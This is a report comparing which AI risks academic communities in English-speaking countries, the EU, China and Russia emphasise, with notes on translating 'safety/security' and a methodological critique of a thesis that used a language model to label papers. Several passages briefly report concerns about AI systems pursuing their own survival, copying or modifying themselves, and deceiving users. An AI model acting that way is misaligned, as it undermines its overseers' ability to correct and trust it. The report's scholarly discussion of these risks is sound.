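# How national academic communities differ in which AI risks they take seriously

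## The four research communities and the risks they name

Computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and scholars of international relations have written extensively about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), but the emphasis differs from country to country. Some write about machines that nobody can switch off, others about software that already treats defendants unfairly, and others about citizens who get their answers from a model that a foreign company trained. People planning international work on AI safety need to know which risks each research community takes seriously. The four communities that matter most for this purpose are researchers in the English-speaking countries, the European Union, China and Russia.

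### Who counts as what

This report groups authors by where they work. "English-speaking" means authors at institutions in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. "European" means authors at institutions in the European Union, even when they write in English. "Chinese" and "Russian" mean authors at institutions in China and Russia, whether they write in English or their country's language.

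*Artificial Intelligence and Security* (Turobov, 2022) examines how the use of AI in national security has developed. It is in English but counts as Russian because it came out of a project at the Higher School of Economics, a Russian university. *The Doctrine of Information Security of the Russian Federation* (Kamusella, 2026) traces Russian policy, but it comes from the University of St Andrews in Scotland. It therefore counts as English-speaking scholarship about Russia and is not evidence of what Russian scholars worry about.

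Some work is hard to assign to one community. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award in computer science, was born in China, spent thirty years at American universities and moved to Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2004. Yao's work since then counts as Chinese under this rule, even if it draws on the American years. In 2023 Yao and the policy scholar Lan Xue joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of AI who work in Canada, in a paper on extreme risks. A fair count either lists such joint papers separately or includes them under each community.

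### Scholars, governments and the public

Claims about "what China thinks" of AI risk often conflate what scholars publish, what the government says and what the public fears. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, distinguishes the scholars' views from the government's. In 2021 Wen Gao, a dean at Peking University and the director of a major laboratory, co-wrote a paper warning that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, could cause an "intelligence explosion" by improving itself repeatedly until it far surpassed human abilities. Senior party leaders had for years repeated that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan infers from the context that they meant national security and sovereign control over the technology.

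Official Chinese views are easy to mistake for academic ones, partly because Chinese academics fill many of the government's advisory bodies. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements by scientists and officials in both countries. They report that Chinese "experts", unlike American ones, discuss AI output that violates socialist values, but every quotation they print on that point comes from TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. The Chinese scientists they quote talk about intelligence explosions, machines that fight for their own survival and superintelligence. The contrast may hold for the two countries' official documents, but this evidence does not establish it for scholars. The collection also cannot show how common any view is, because Wasil and Durgin looked for statements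 that acknowledged extreme risks and did not aim to be systematic.

The same caution applies to Russia. President Vladimir Putin warned about models trained on foreign values and called for human control over AI agents at the AI Journey conference on 26 November 2026, according to RBC's *Путин напомнил о «черном октябре», говоря о регулировании ИИ* (2026). The speech is evidence of the Kremlin's concerns, but only Russian publications can show whether Russian researchers share them.

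Measuring public fear of AI takes surveys, and because scholars run them, readers can mistake the public's fears for the scholars' own. The *Supplementary Materials (AI Risk)*, an inventory of 81 English-language studies behind a review of the field, includes work on how people in Singapore perceive AI risk and on how different publics think about AI. Such papers record what respondents fear, which may differ from what the researchers fear. Scholars can also influence the public. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay built mostly on Chinese-language sources, many of them speeches to domestic audiences, argues that the experts it discusses are among the most prominent voices an interested layperson in China will have heard on the subject.

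### The families of risk

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Wasil and Durgin quote an example that Bengio gave the US Senate in 2023. If developers give a system a goal that implies keeping itself running, the system has something like a survival objective. If they also specified the goal badly, and the system is powerful enough, they may find the mistake only when they can no longer fix it. The two risks are related but distinct, because people might regain control after a limited accident, and humanity could in principle die out through an AI system that obeyed its user throughout.

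That last possibility is a form of misuse, in which a person uses a working system to cause harm. Four US senators in Wasil and Durgin's collection named the risk that AI could help someone develop a biological weapon.

Present harms are damage that AI already does, such as discrimination, invasion of privacy and false information. One example is a sentencing algorithm biased against one group of defendants. Sheehan notes that some people in AI policy think talk of speculative catastrophes distracts from these harms, so the choice between the families of risk is disputed.

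Sovereignty risks come in two forms. Information sovereignty is a state's claim to control the information that circulates on its territory, including what AI models tell its citizens. Technological sovereignty is a state's ability to build and run key technologies without depending on foreign suppliers. Putin gave an example of each in his speech. According to Kommersant's newspaper report *Путин* (2026), he said that a model trained on foreign values quietly suggests those values to millions of people, and that Russia must never let someone abroad push a button and make everything stop working. He recalled that foreign partners had left and put Russian companies in a difficult position.

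The last family, military instability, covers ways AI could make war more likely or harder to contain. For instance, an automated warning system might misclassify an exercise as an attack and leave commanders only minutes to respond.

These families of risk overlap. Sheehan lists AI-driven targeting for weapons among present-day harms, but another author might well file it under military risk. A text about a fake video of a minister is about a present harm if the author's concern is the people the video deceives, and about information sovereignty if the concern is the state's control over what circulates. Vocabulary alone does not settle which family a text belongs to. *AI Safety in China #20*, an issue of an English-language newsletter, reports that an international relations scholar at Tongji University in Shanghai wants to classify existential risk from AI, the first family, as a national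 security issue.

### Anquan and bezopasnost

Chinese and Russian mostly use one word for what English divides into "safety" and "security." Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) describes the usual distinction, in which safety is about preventing harm in general, while security often implies an adversary. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both, so a text with "AI safety" in its translated title may be about censorship, defending models against hackers, or alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

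TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI cover very different risks in one *anquan* document. In the passages that Wasil and Durgin translate, providers must watch for models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves, which Western safety researchers would recognise as a concern about control. Providers must also screen what users type, and suspend anyone who enters prohibited material three times in a row or five times in a day. The list of dangerous content begins with incitement to subvert state power. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examines standards from China's internet regulator and calls key aspects of the state's approach "fundamentally unsafe" by the standards of freer societies.

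Older titles mislead in a different way. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) gives a Chinese think tank's paper the English title "AI Security White Paper", which suggests cyber defence. But the paper's discussion of what security means starts from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and also covers ethics and the public interventions of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

Context often helps show whether *anquan* means safety or security. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. The call appeared in a subsection on public security, after food and drug safety and the control of biological hazards, while generative content came up in a separate section. Sheehan concluded from this placement that the leadership had large-scale threats to public safety in mind, and ruled out censorship with some confidence. It remained unclear which threats the leadership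 meant. An official explainer mentioned jobs and privacy, while an article in the *People's Daily* pointed to the most advanced models. Where the context doesn't settle the meaning, Sheehan writes "safety/security", a sensible practice for anyone translating these texts.

The ambiguity bothers Chinese engineers as well. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "This *anquan* is not that *anquan*"), a paper from Wuhan University, argues that using one word for both safety and security confuses risk analysis and the interpretation of standards. Zhao proposes using *anquan* mainly for safety and *anbao* (安保) for security. Existing standards and laws would keep their titles, which would remain ambiguous even if the proposal were widely adopted.

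Russian *bezopasnost* (безопасность) also covers both safety and security. The dictionary OpenRussian translates it as "safety, security", and its sample sentences range from a walk through a rough neighbourhood to the US Department of Homeland Security. The bibliographic record for *Specific features of ensuring the functional safety of automated systems* (Gavrilov and Zatsarinny, 2024) uses both translations, with "functional safety" in the English title and "functional security" in the English keywords. Functional safety is an engineer's term for safety that depends on equipment working correctly. The abstract discusses evasion attacks, in which an adversary crafts input to fool a system, so "security" is probably the more accurate translation.

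| Term | Transliteration | Usual English | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 安全 | *anquan* | safety, security | May refer to content control, cyber defence or alignment |
| 通用人工智能 | *tongyong rengong zhineng* | general AI, AGI | Literally "general-purpose artificial intelligence" |
| 生存风险 | *shengcun fengxian* | existential risk | Narrower than *anquan* |
| 对齐 | *duiqi* | alignment | The technical research field |
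| безопасность | *bezopasnost* | safety, security | Same ambiguity as *anquan* |
| информационная безопасность | *informatsionnaya bezopasnost* | information security | Includes the effect of content on society |

Wasil and Durgin began their Chinese search with the term for general AI and added the terms for existential risk and alignment as they searched. A text that uses any of these three terms is much more likely to be about advanced AI than one that uses only *anquan*.

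English titles can be misleading too. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) criticizes technical and policy writers for using the two terms interchangeably. Fearnley and Habli argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that "safety" has expanded to cover both milder harms and new kinds of harm. *Alignment and Safety Part One*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats "AI safety" as current shorthand for safety from existential risk, though the term also covers wider concerns. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

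### What Russians mean by information security

Russian official documents traditionally use "information security" for what English speakers call cybersecurity, as *Digital transformation in Russia* (Martynova and Shcherbovich, 2024) points out. The Russian term is much broader, however. The governing text, the *Doctrine of Information Security of the Russian Federation* (President of the Russian Federation, 2016), defines it as "the state of protection of the individual, society and the State" against information threats from inside or outside the country. These threats include attacks on critical networks, theft of personal data, biased foreign reporting about Russia, and "information pressure" that erodes traditional spiritual and moral values, especially among the young. The doctrine also treats dependence on foreign software and electronics as a weakness, so it covers both kinds of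 sovereignty.

Circuit's *The trouble with translating cyber* explains that the UK's strategy protects the systems that underpin the internet, while Russia's also gives the state authority over what information is available on them. This difference has delayed practical work. According to the EastWest Institute's *Russia-U.S. Bilateral on Cybersecurity*, several bodies spent more than a decade trying to produce a Russian-American glossary but could not agree on the word "cybersecurity". The institute's own group resolved this by agreeing to treat "cyber" as a subset of "information".

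Under the broad definition, a hacker who corrupts a bank's AI model and a foreign chatbot that weakens teenagers' attachment to traditional values both threaten information security. Russian law now reflects this. A statute of July 2026 creates two categories of AI model, "sovereign" and "national", and a model must pass a check that it fits traditional Russian values to gain either status, according to a summary on a Russian programmers' forum, *Госдума России приняла закон «О поддержке развития технологий искусственного интеллекта»* (2026). The rules on status apply from March 2027, according to Kommersant's *Рынок набирается синтетического ума* (2026). Kamusella reads the law as a plausible extension of the 2016 doctrine. That seems right as a description of the ideas, but Kamusella also warns that even if a measure is consistent with the doctrine, this does not prove that the doctrine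 caused it.

Scholars use similarly broad terms. From Moscow, Evgeny Pashentsev coordinated the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting's 2024 report, *Malicious Use of AI and Challenges to Psychological Security of BRICS Countries*. The phrase "psychological security" has no settled counterpart in English-language AI safety.

### Where each community publishes

English-speaking and European researchers share many outlets. Of the 81 studies in the *Supplementary Materials*, 60 are journal articles, 18 are conference papers, two are book chapters and one is a preprint, a paper shared online before peer review. Seven appeared in the journal *AI & Society* and four in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, where lawyers discuss the EU's AI Act. Two conferences also appear more than once: FAccT, on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, and AIES,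 on AI, ethics and society.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, is the only preprint, and the compilers had to add it by hand. Much English-language work on loss of control appears on the preprint server arXiv or on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, so a journal search will miss a good part of it.

Chinese social scientists and lawyers publish largely in Chinese-language journals. The main database of these journals is China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), and the Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index (CSSCI) lists a selection of them. Chinese computer scientists often write for international readers, and Sheehan finds that their technical safety papers frequently build on work from Western universities. These scientists also speak at events such as the World AI Conference in Shanghai and sign joint statements at the International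 Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Zhao's paper on terminology is written in Chinese but posted on arXiv.

Russian work is spread across technical journals, university working papers and institute reports. Gavrilov and Zatsarinny published in *Sistemy i Sredstva Informatiki* ("Systems and Means of Informatics"). *Анализ тенденций влияния искусственного интеллекта на геополитику и безопасность* (Masloboev and Tsygichko, 2025) covers AI's influence on geopolitics and security, but it appeared in a technical journal, *Reliability and Quality of Complex Systems*, where political scientists are unlikely to look. Turobov's working paper is in English, and Pashentsev's report came out in English, Chinese and Russian.

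## How to compare the literatures fairly

The four communities publish in different languages and different places, so anyone who compares them has to decide which papers to count before learning what those papers discuss. Each decision can make scholars in different countries seem to differ when they don't, or hide a real difference between them. Researchers usually choose the databases, choose the search terms, screen the results, label the topics in each paper, check the labels, correct for differences in the mix of papers, and finally interpret the results.

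The closest thing to a direct test is *Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics* (Jiang, 2025), a master's thesis from the University of Helsinki. It compares 844 Chinese-language articles by authors at Chinese institutions with 598 English-language articles by authors at EU institutions, all published between 2015 and 2024. Jiang used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to record whether each article discussed each of 29 topics: 13 ethical issues, 11 remedies and five kinds of participant. Jiang then compared topic densities, meaning the share of papers in each collection that discuss a given topic.

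Autonomy and privacy were the top issues in both Chinese and European papers. Chinese papers gave more weight to security and "uncontrollability", Jiang's term for AI behaviour that escapes human understanding or control, while European papers gave more to transparency, fairness and inclusivity. The top remedies in both were ethical standards and responsible use, but Chinese papers more often proposed legislation, and European papers more often proposed human oversight and ethical product design. These findings are roughly what most people would have guessed about China and the EU, so readers may accept them without checking Jiang's method.

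### Choosing databases

Web of Science, the usual starting point for such studies, consists almost entirely of English-language papers. *Large-scale comparison of bibliographic data sources* (2020) put the English share at 96%, compared with 90% for its competitor Scopus. *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (2025) examined about 5.9 million articles and reviews from Web of Science's three main journal indexes and found that 0.07% were in Chinese and 0.03% in Russian. A search limited to Web of Science therefore compares Europeans with only the minority of Chinese and Russian scholars who publish in English-language journals.

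Jiang avoided this by taking the Chinese papers from CNKI, limited to journals in CSSCI and in its counterpart for science and engineering. But the collection includes only papers in Chinese, and Chinese computer scientists publish a great deal in English. Only 139 of the 844 Chinese papers are science papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, tracks English-language research on AI safety, and ETO's *AI safety* lists 6,772 articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at a Chinese organisation. ETO defines safety very broadly, and its classifier lets in some irrelevant papers, but even a small fraction of those articles would far outnumber Jiang's 139. The thesis is therefore mostly evidence about Chinese social scientists.

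The European side has the opposite gap. Jiang kept only papers in English, which excludes work such as a German lawyer's article written in German for German judges. *Non-English language publications in Citation Indexes* (2019) found that publications in authors' native languages matter most in the social sciences and humanities.

Two databases that both favour English can still disagree. Tararina, Gorshkova and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and social dynamics in artificial intelligence and society*, ran the same query in Web of Science and Scopus and got collections of similar size, 10,500 and 9,860 papers. Yet China's count was 4,851 in the first and 2,265 in the second, and Spain's fell from 2,855 to 803. (The American and Chinese figures for Web of Science add up to far more than 10,500, so they probably count appearances by authors rather than papers.)

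OpenAlex, a free database with wider coverage, has mislabeled many Chinese-language papers as English. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (Zheng, Miao and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly 60–70% of China's supposedly English-language papers in OpenAlex between 2003 and 2011 came from CNKI, but almost none did by 2016. In a hand-checked sample of these CNKI papers, 99% were in Chinese. A graph of Chinese output drawn from OpenAlex therefore shows a boom and collapse that didn't happen.

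This affects findings about AI as well. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) uses OpenAlex data to show China's share of AI publications rising from under 5% to nearly 36%. The rise is not in doubt, but Hung has China overtaking the United States between 2005 and 2006, when OpenAlex was taking in CNKI papers in bulk, which may partly explain the date. Hung also notes that OpenAlex records an institution for only about 51% of AI publications, so nobody can assign the rest to a country.

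### Choosing search terms

Jiang searched the Chinese literature for "artificial intelligence" together with either *lunli* (ethics) or *daode* (morality), and the English literature for "artificial", "intelligence" and "ethics". A paper about machine morality that never used the word "ethics" could therefore enter the Chinese collection but not the European one. Adding "moral" to the English search would have fixed this.

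The bigger problem for anyone interested in existential risk is the word "ethics". *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified papers at machine learning, language technology and ethics conferences, and found that safety and ethics are largely separate literatures. Safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics, and 97.1% of the safety papers appeared at mainstream technical conferences rather than at the three ethics conferences. A search for "ethics" will find plenty of work on fairness and privacy but miss many papers on loss of control, which use the terms "alignment" or "safety" instead. Jiang's thesis cannot show how much researchers in either region worry about extinction, and Jiang does not claim that it can.

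A review's search terms sometimes determine which risks look prominent. For *Towards a Privacy and Security-Aware Framework for Ethical AI*, Korobenko, Nikiforova and Sharma (2024) searched Scopus for AI ethics papers that also mentioned "privacy" or "security", and ended up with 73. That search suited their goal of building a privacy and security framework, but the 73 papers are not evidence that AI ethicists care most about privacy.

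Small differences in search wording also change how many papers a study collects. Jiang's search found 2,339 Chinese papers from 2015 to 2024. Another study of CNKI, *人工智能伦理的研究现状、前沿演进与治理对策* (roughly, "The state, frontier and governance of AI ethics research"), covered one more year and analysed 1,365.

Broad search terms can return irrelevant papers. Tararina and colleagues included "moral*" and "social impact*" in their query, where the asterisk stands for any ending. Their list of leading sources in Web of Science includes a journal of geoscience and remote sensing. A prominent author in their collaboration network is named Moral-Garcia, and the search may have matched the surname.

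The table shows how much such choices change a simple comparison of the United States and China. It includes *Charting the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Qiu, Cheng and Huang, 2025), which searched Web of Science for "artificial intelligen*" and "ethic*". All four counts cover only papers in English.

| Count | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, AI safety, 2019–2024 | 11,829 | 6,772 | 1.7 |
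| Tararina and colleagues, AI ethics, Web of Science, 2020–2025 | 9,291 | 4,851 | 1.9 |
| Tararina and colleagues, AI ethics, Scopus, 2020–2025 | 5,378 | 2,265 | 2.4 |
| Qiu and colleagues, AI ethics, Web of Science, 2015–2025 | 1,033 | 364 | 2.8 |

The comparison also depends on how joint papers are counted. ETO credits a country with a whole article if at least one author works there. Hung splits the credit, so a paper with four American authors, one Chinese and one French counts as four-sixths American. ETO's method favours countries whose researchers often collaborate with colleagues abroad.

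The same caution applies to claims about the share of AI research that concerns safety. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts that share at about 2% of all AI research for 2018 to 2023. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* finds 8.3% for 2026 at three leading machine learning conferences. Both figures can be right because they cover different years and very different sets of papers. A country whose researchers publish mostly at those conferences would look far more concerned about safety than one whose researchers publish in engineering journals.

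### Screening the results

Jiang's searches returned 2,339 Chinese papers and 879 European ones. To bring the two sets closer in size, Jiang kept all the Chinese science papers but cut some of the social science ones. For each year with 30 or more social science papers, Jiang kept only the 30% that ranked highest for relevance. Jiang kept European papers that were open access or covered by the University of Helsinki's subscriptions, then checked the titles and removed papers on other subjects.

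Keeping only the Chinese papers that ranked highest for relevance to "AI ethics" probably raised the Chinese densities. A high-ranking paper is more likely to be a general survey that covers privacy, fairness, security and jobs, while a study of one hospital's software will rank low and be excluded. The European papers were not filtered this way. Jiang didn't need the filter, because a share doesn't depend on the size of the collection. A random 30% sample would have saved the same labour without favouring surveys.

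The access rule's effect is less predictable. It removed about a third of the European papers, and those that were inaccessible behind paywalls may come disproportionately from certain fields or publishers.

Screening also lowered the share of social science, from 93% of the Chinese papers the search found to 84% of those Jiang analysed. Both figures depend on which journals the two Chinese indexes include, so neither is the true share for Chinese scholarship.

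### Labelling the topics

Earlier researchers, such as Zhu (2024), whose review of Chinese articles Jiang used as a template, read and labelled every paper by hand. Jiang instead used a language model, which can label 1,442 full papers cheaply. But because the prompt was "Does the following paper discuss any of these topics?", a single sentence on privacy could be enough for a paper about robot surgeons to count as discussing privacy. Jiang acknowledges that the prompt should have asked for topics central to the paper.

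Jiang defined the topics carefully but gave the model only their names, in Chinese for the Chinese papers and in English for the European ones. The Chinese name for "security" was *anquanxing* (安全性), the noun formed from *anquan*, which also means safety. A paper about whether self-driving cars crash would count under *anquanxing* if it were Chinese, but might not count under "security" if it were European. So the finding that Chinese scholars stress security more could come partly from the translation. One way to test this would be to list "safety" and "security" as separate English topics and add them together.

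European and Chinese articles counted under "Autonomy and agency" may address different concerns. Jiang's definition covers people's right to make their own decisions, the risk of AI systems acting uncontrollably, and the rights of AI agents. The Chinese label includes *zhutixing* (主体性), a word for being a subject, which also fits debates about whether a machine can be a legal person. A European article on patients' consent and a Chinese article on robots' legal status would therefore both count.

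### Checking the labels

Jiang hand-labelled 78 papers to see how often the model was right. The papers came from eight groups, one for each combination of region, discipline (science or social science) and period (2015–2019 or 2020–2024). Each group supplied ten papers, except European social science before 2020, which had only eight.

Jiang scored the model with F1, a standard measure that combines two others. Precision is the share of the model's yeses that are correct. Recall is the share of the papers that really discuss the topic that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

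F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1, and a low value for either precision or recall keeps it low. If the model labels seven papers as discussing the topic and only one does, precision is 0.14. Even if the model found every relevant paper, giving a recall of 1, F1 is only 0.25.

Jiang set 0.65 as the threshold for good performance. Of the 232 checks, one for each of 29 topics in eight groups, 169 (72.8%) passed. Jiang ranks the model's performance as worst on Chinese social science, Chinese science and European science, all from 2020 to 2024, and these three groups hold most of the papers (1,005 of 1,442).

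A model can pass on F1 and still badly misestimate how many papers discuss a topic. If half the papers in a group discuss it and the model labels every paper as discussing it, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67, which is high enough to pass. The measured density would be 100% when the true density is 50%. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), a study of how language models label posts about homelessness, also makes the general point that a model can agree fairly well with human labels and still count far too many or too few cases. Jiang found that the usual error was overcounting.

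False alarms distort the comparison most when their rate differs between languages. Suppose 30% of papers in each region discuss a topic and the model correctly flags 90% of them. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the other papers in English but 25% in Chinese, the measured shares are 34% and about 45%. The regions would appear to differ clearly even though the true share is the same in both.

Jiang tried to correct the labels, but the method doesn't work. For each topic in each group, Jiang calculated how often the model had been right and multiplied each label (1 for yes, 0 for no) by that proportion. Results of 0.5 or above became yes, and the rest became no. A no therefore never changes, and a yes changes only if the model was right less than half the time, in which case every yes for that topic in that group becomes a no.

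If a model flags seven out of ten papers for a topic, including the only one that discusses it, it is right about that paper and the three it didn't flag. Its score is therefore 0.4, and the topic is removed from every paper in the group. If it had been right about five, the topic would have stayed, even on papers flagged by mistake. In the largest group, the answers on ten papers could determine whether 568 papers kept a topic or lost it. Jiang dropped the three least reliable topics (algorithmic literacy, public education and environmental harms) from the analysis, but applied this rule to the rest.

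A better correction leaves the individual labels alone and adjusts the total. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses one known as the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true share = (measured share − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

In the example above, the Chinese figure becomes (0.445 − 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.25), or 30%, and the English figure also returns to 30%. But the formula needs good estimates of both error rates, and ten papers are too few to provide them. If seven of the ten don't discuss the topic, an estimated false alarm rate of 25% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. With a hundred papers that don't discuss the topic, the standard error would be about four points.

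Jiang hand-labelled 78 papers, or 5.4% of the collection, which is within the 5–10% that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends for expert labelling. But the 78 were spread over eight groups, and the largest group had hand labels for under 2% of its papers. Even a larger random sample may contain few of the model's errors. In an example from *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a random check of 250 job postings finds only about 18 that the model wrongly rejected, scattered across ten categories. For a comparison like Jiang's, it would be better to sample separately from the papers the model accepted and those it rejected in each language, since false positives occur only among the accepted papers and false negatives only among the rejected ones.

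Researchers can use existing software to correct the final estimate. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists packages that do this by combining a small set of hand labels with a large set of machine labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) explains that hand labels alone give an unbiased but imprecise estimate, while simply mixing them with machine labels gives a more precise estimate that may be biased. Today's models would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o-mini did, but their mistakes could still differ between Chinese and English, so the check remains necessary.

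### Correcting for discipline and date

Jiang divided the number of yeses by the number of papers, which corrects for the size of each collection but not for its mix of disciplines. Social science accounts for 705 of the 844 Chinese papers but only 271 of the 598 European ones. If social scientists and engineers write about different things, the two regions will look different even when each discipline writes about the same things in both.

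Suppose a topic appears in 60% of social science papers and 40% of science papers everywhere. In the Chinese collection, it would appear in 423 social science papers and about 56 science papers, or 57% of the total. In the European collection, it would appear in about 163 social science papers and 131 science papers, or 49%. The eight-point gap comes entirely from the collections' different proportions of social science and science papers.

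Reweighting removes the gap caused by the regions' different mixes of disciplines. The researcher calculates the density within each discipline, then averages the two using the same weights for both regions. With equal weights, each region comes out at (60 + 40) / 2, or 50%.

| Region | Social science papers | Science papers | Raw density | Reweighted density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 705 (60% discuss the topic) | 139 (40%) | 57% | 50% |
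| EU | 271 (60%) | 327 (40%) | 49% | 50% |

The same arithmetic can be used to quickly check any raw figure from the thesis. Social science makes up 84% of the Chinese collection and 45% of the European one, a difference of 38 points. This difference creates a false regional gap 38% as large as the gap between disciplines, so a 20-point gap between disciplines produces a gap of about eight points between regions. The difference in social science's share could not by itself produce a regional gap of more than 38 points.

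If the regions differ within a discipline, the choice of weights affects the answer. If 70% of Chinese social science papers discussed the topic and the other figures stayed the same, equal weights would give 55% for China and 50% for the EU. Weights that match the combined collection, which is about two-thirds social science, would give 60% and 54%. It's best to publish the figures for each discipline first, so that readers can apply their own weights.

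It is unclear how much this matters for Jiang's findings. Jiang charted the disciplines separately and reports that social scientists and scientists follow a similar pattern in both regions, which suggests that reweighting would change the results for many topics only a little. But "science" and "social science" are broad categories. If one region's scientists are mostly doctors and the other's mostly engineers, reweighting by these two categories won't correct for that difference. *国内外医疗人工智能伦理研究热点及可视化分析* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares Chinese and international research on medical AI ethics alone. This keeps the field constant, but the results don't cover other fields.

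The comparison should also account for publication dates. About 18% of the Chinese papers appeared before 2020, compared with 4% of the European ones, so the ten-year average for China includes more work from before ChatGPT. Comparing only papers from 2020–2024 (693 Chinese and 575 European) would largely remove this difference.

Comparing the two periods is much harder. Jiang reports that European concern about uncontrollability is fading, but the earlier period has only 23 European papers. If ten of them discussed the topic, the density would be 43%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 63%. One paper more or less would change that density by about four percentage points. Jiang had already labelled 18 of the 23 by hand, and reading the other five would at least have removed the model's errors from this baseline. The evidence for the reported rise in Chinese scientists' discussion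 of "severe harms" is even weaker, because its baseline is only 14 papers.

### Interpreting what is left

Jiang's finding that privacy is a leading concern in both regions is the most believable. "Privacy" means much the same in both languages, and the finding doesn't depend on a gap between two uncertain numbers. The finding that both regions are concerned with autonomy is less reliable because "autonomy" is defined so broadly.

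The Chinese emphasis on security has the least support of the differences because of how the term was translated. The emphasis on uncontrollability is more interesting, since the Chinese label (不可控性) closely matches the English. If it remains after reweighting and a proper check of the labels, it would mean that Chinese social scientists and lawyers discuss loss of control more than most Western readers assume. Europe's lead on transparency and fairness could shrink after reweighting, because the European collection has far more science papers, and engineers work on explaining models and removing bias from them. Jiang attributes the regional differences partly to Confucian and liberal traditions, but that explanation is premature until the differences are confirmed.

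Topic density also measures what scholars write about, which may not be what worries them most. Jiang suggests that Chinese authors avoid the phrase "human rights" because it is politically sensitive, while writing increasingly about privacy, fairness and transparency. Counting only that phrase would badly understate their interest in human rights.

Other comparisons of Chinese and international work find different contrasts, which is a reason for caution. Li Youhuan and Shou Songtao (2024), in *基于CiteSpace的人工智能伦理风险研究进展*, compared keywords from CNKI and Web of Science and found that Chinese work on AI's ethical risks stressed education and governance, while foreign work stressed medicine and mental health. Lai Xianjin (2022), in *人工智能治理研究的发展态势与展望*, made a similar comparison for AI governance and found that Chinese papers clustered around government and the management of society, while English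 papers clustered around more conventional management. These keywords largely reflect which fields publish in each database. Web of Science also contains many papers by Chinese authors (Qiu and colleagues rank China third there), so "English-language" work is not always "foreign".

None of these studies includes Russian-language scholarship, and there seems to be no published comparison that does. Tararina and colleagues work at Russian institutions, but they too searched only for papers in English. Russia is not among ETO's ten leading countries for AI safety, the last of which is Japan with 931 articles. Russians may write little about AI safety, or they may just write about it in Russian. *Публикационная активность в области ИИ* (Higher School of Economics, 2024) reports that Russia's AI publications in Scopus grew 10.9-fold between 2010 and 2023, compared with 7.2-fold worldwide, but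 these figures cover all AI research.

A fair comparison with Russia would have to start from the Russian Science Citation Index, part of the online library eLibrary. Zorina (2025) has already used it, in *Искусственный интеллект в журналистике*, to study Russian publications on AI in journalism. The researcher should search for *bezopasnost* ("safety" or "security") as well as the Russian words for ethics, and should not filter by international citations. *Non-English language publications in Citation Indexes* found that citations of Russian-language papers come mainly from Russia and other former Soviet countries, so a list of the world's most cited papers would leave out most Russian-language papers.

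## What English-language researchers write about: extinction and present harms

Jiang's comparison left out the English-speaking countries, where researchers disagree most openly about which risks deserve attention. AI safety researchers study loss of control, deception by models and catastrophic misuse, while AI ethics researchers study discrimination, surveillance, working conditions and the power of AI companies.

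### Two branches of research

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace safety research to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could end humanity. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned that worry into a set of engineering problems, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase when nobody has told it to avoid one, and how people can supervise a system when they don't have time to check all its work. Safety researchers now test whether models deceive their users, study how models work internally, and design ways to limit the damage from a model that doesn't follow instructions.

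Ethics research grew out of critical theory and the social study of science, and it usually starts from a system already in use. Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024), in *Are the robots taking over?*, mention the well-known cases of a recruitment tool at Amazon that was biased against women and COMPAS, a program for predicting reoffending that was biased against Black defendants. A safety researcher might look for the badly specified goal in such a system, while an ethics researcher is more likely to ask whose goals it serves and who can be held responsible.

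Safety researchers publish mostly at general machine learning conferences, on arXiv and on forums, while ethics researchers publish mostly at FAccT and AIES and in law reviews and social science journals. Some work crosses over. For example, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), published at AIES, argues that even present-day AI could add to existential risk by worsening other known threats to humanity.

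Much of the money for safety research comes from AI companies, which employ many of the researchers, and from donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. The largest of these donors is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Ethics researchers depend more on universities, public science agencies and foundations such as Ford and MacArthur, though technology companies have also paid for some of their work.

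### How far the two groups work together

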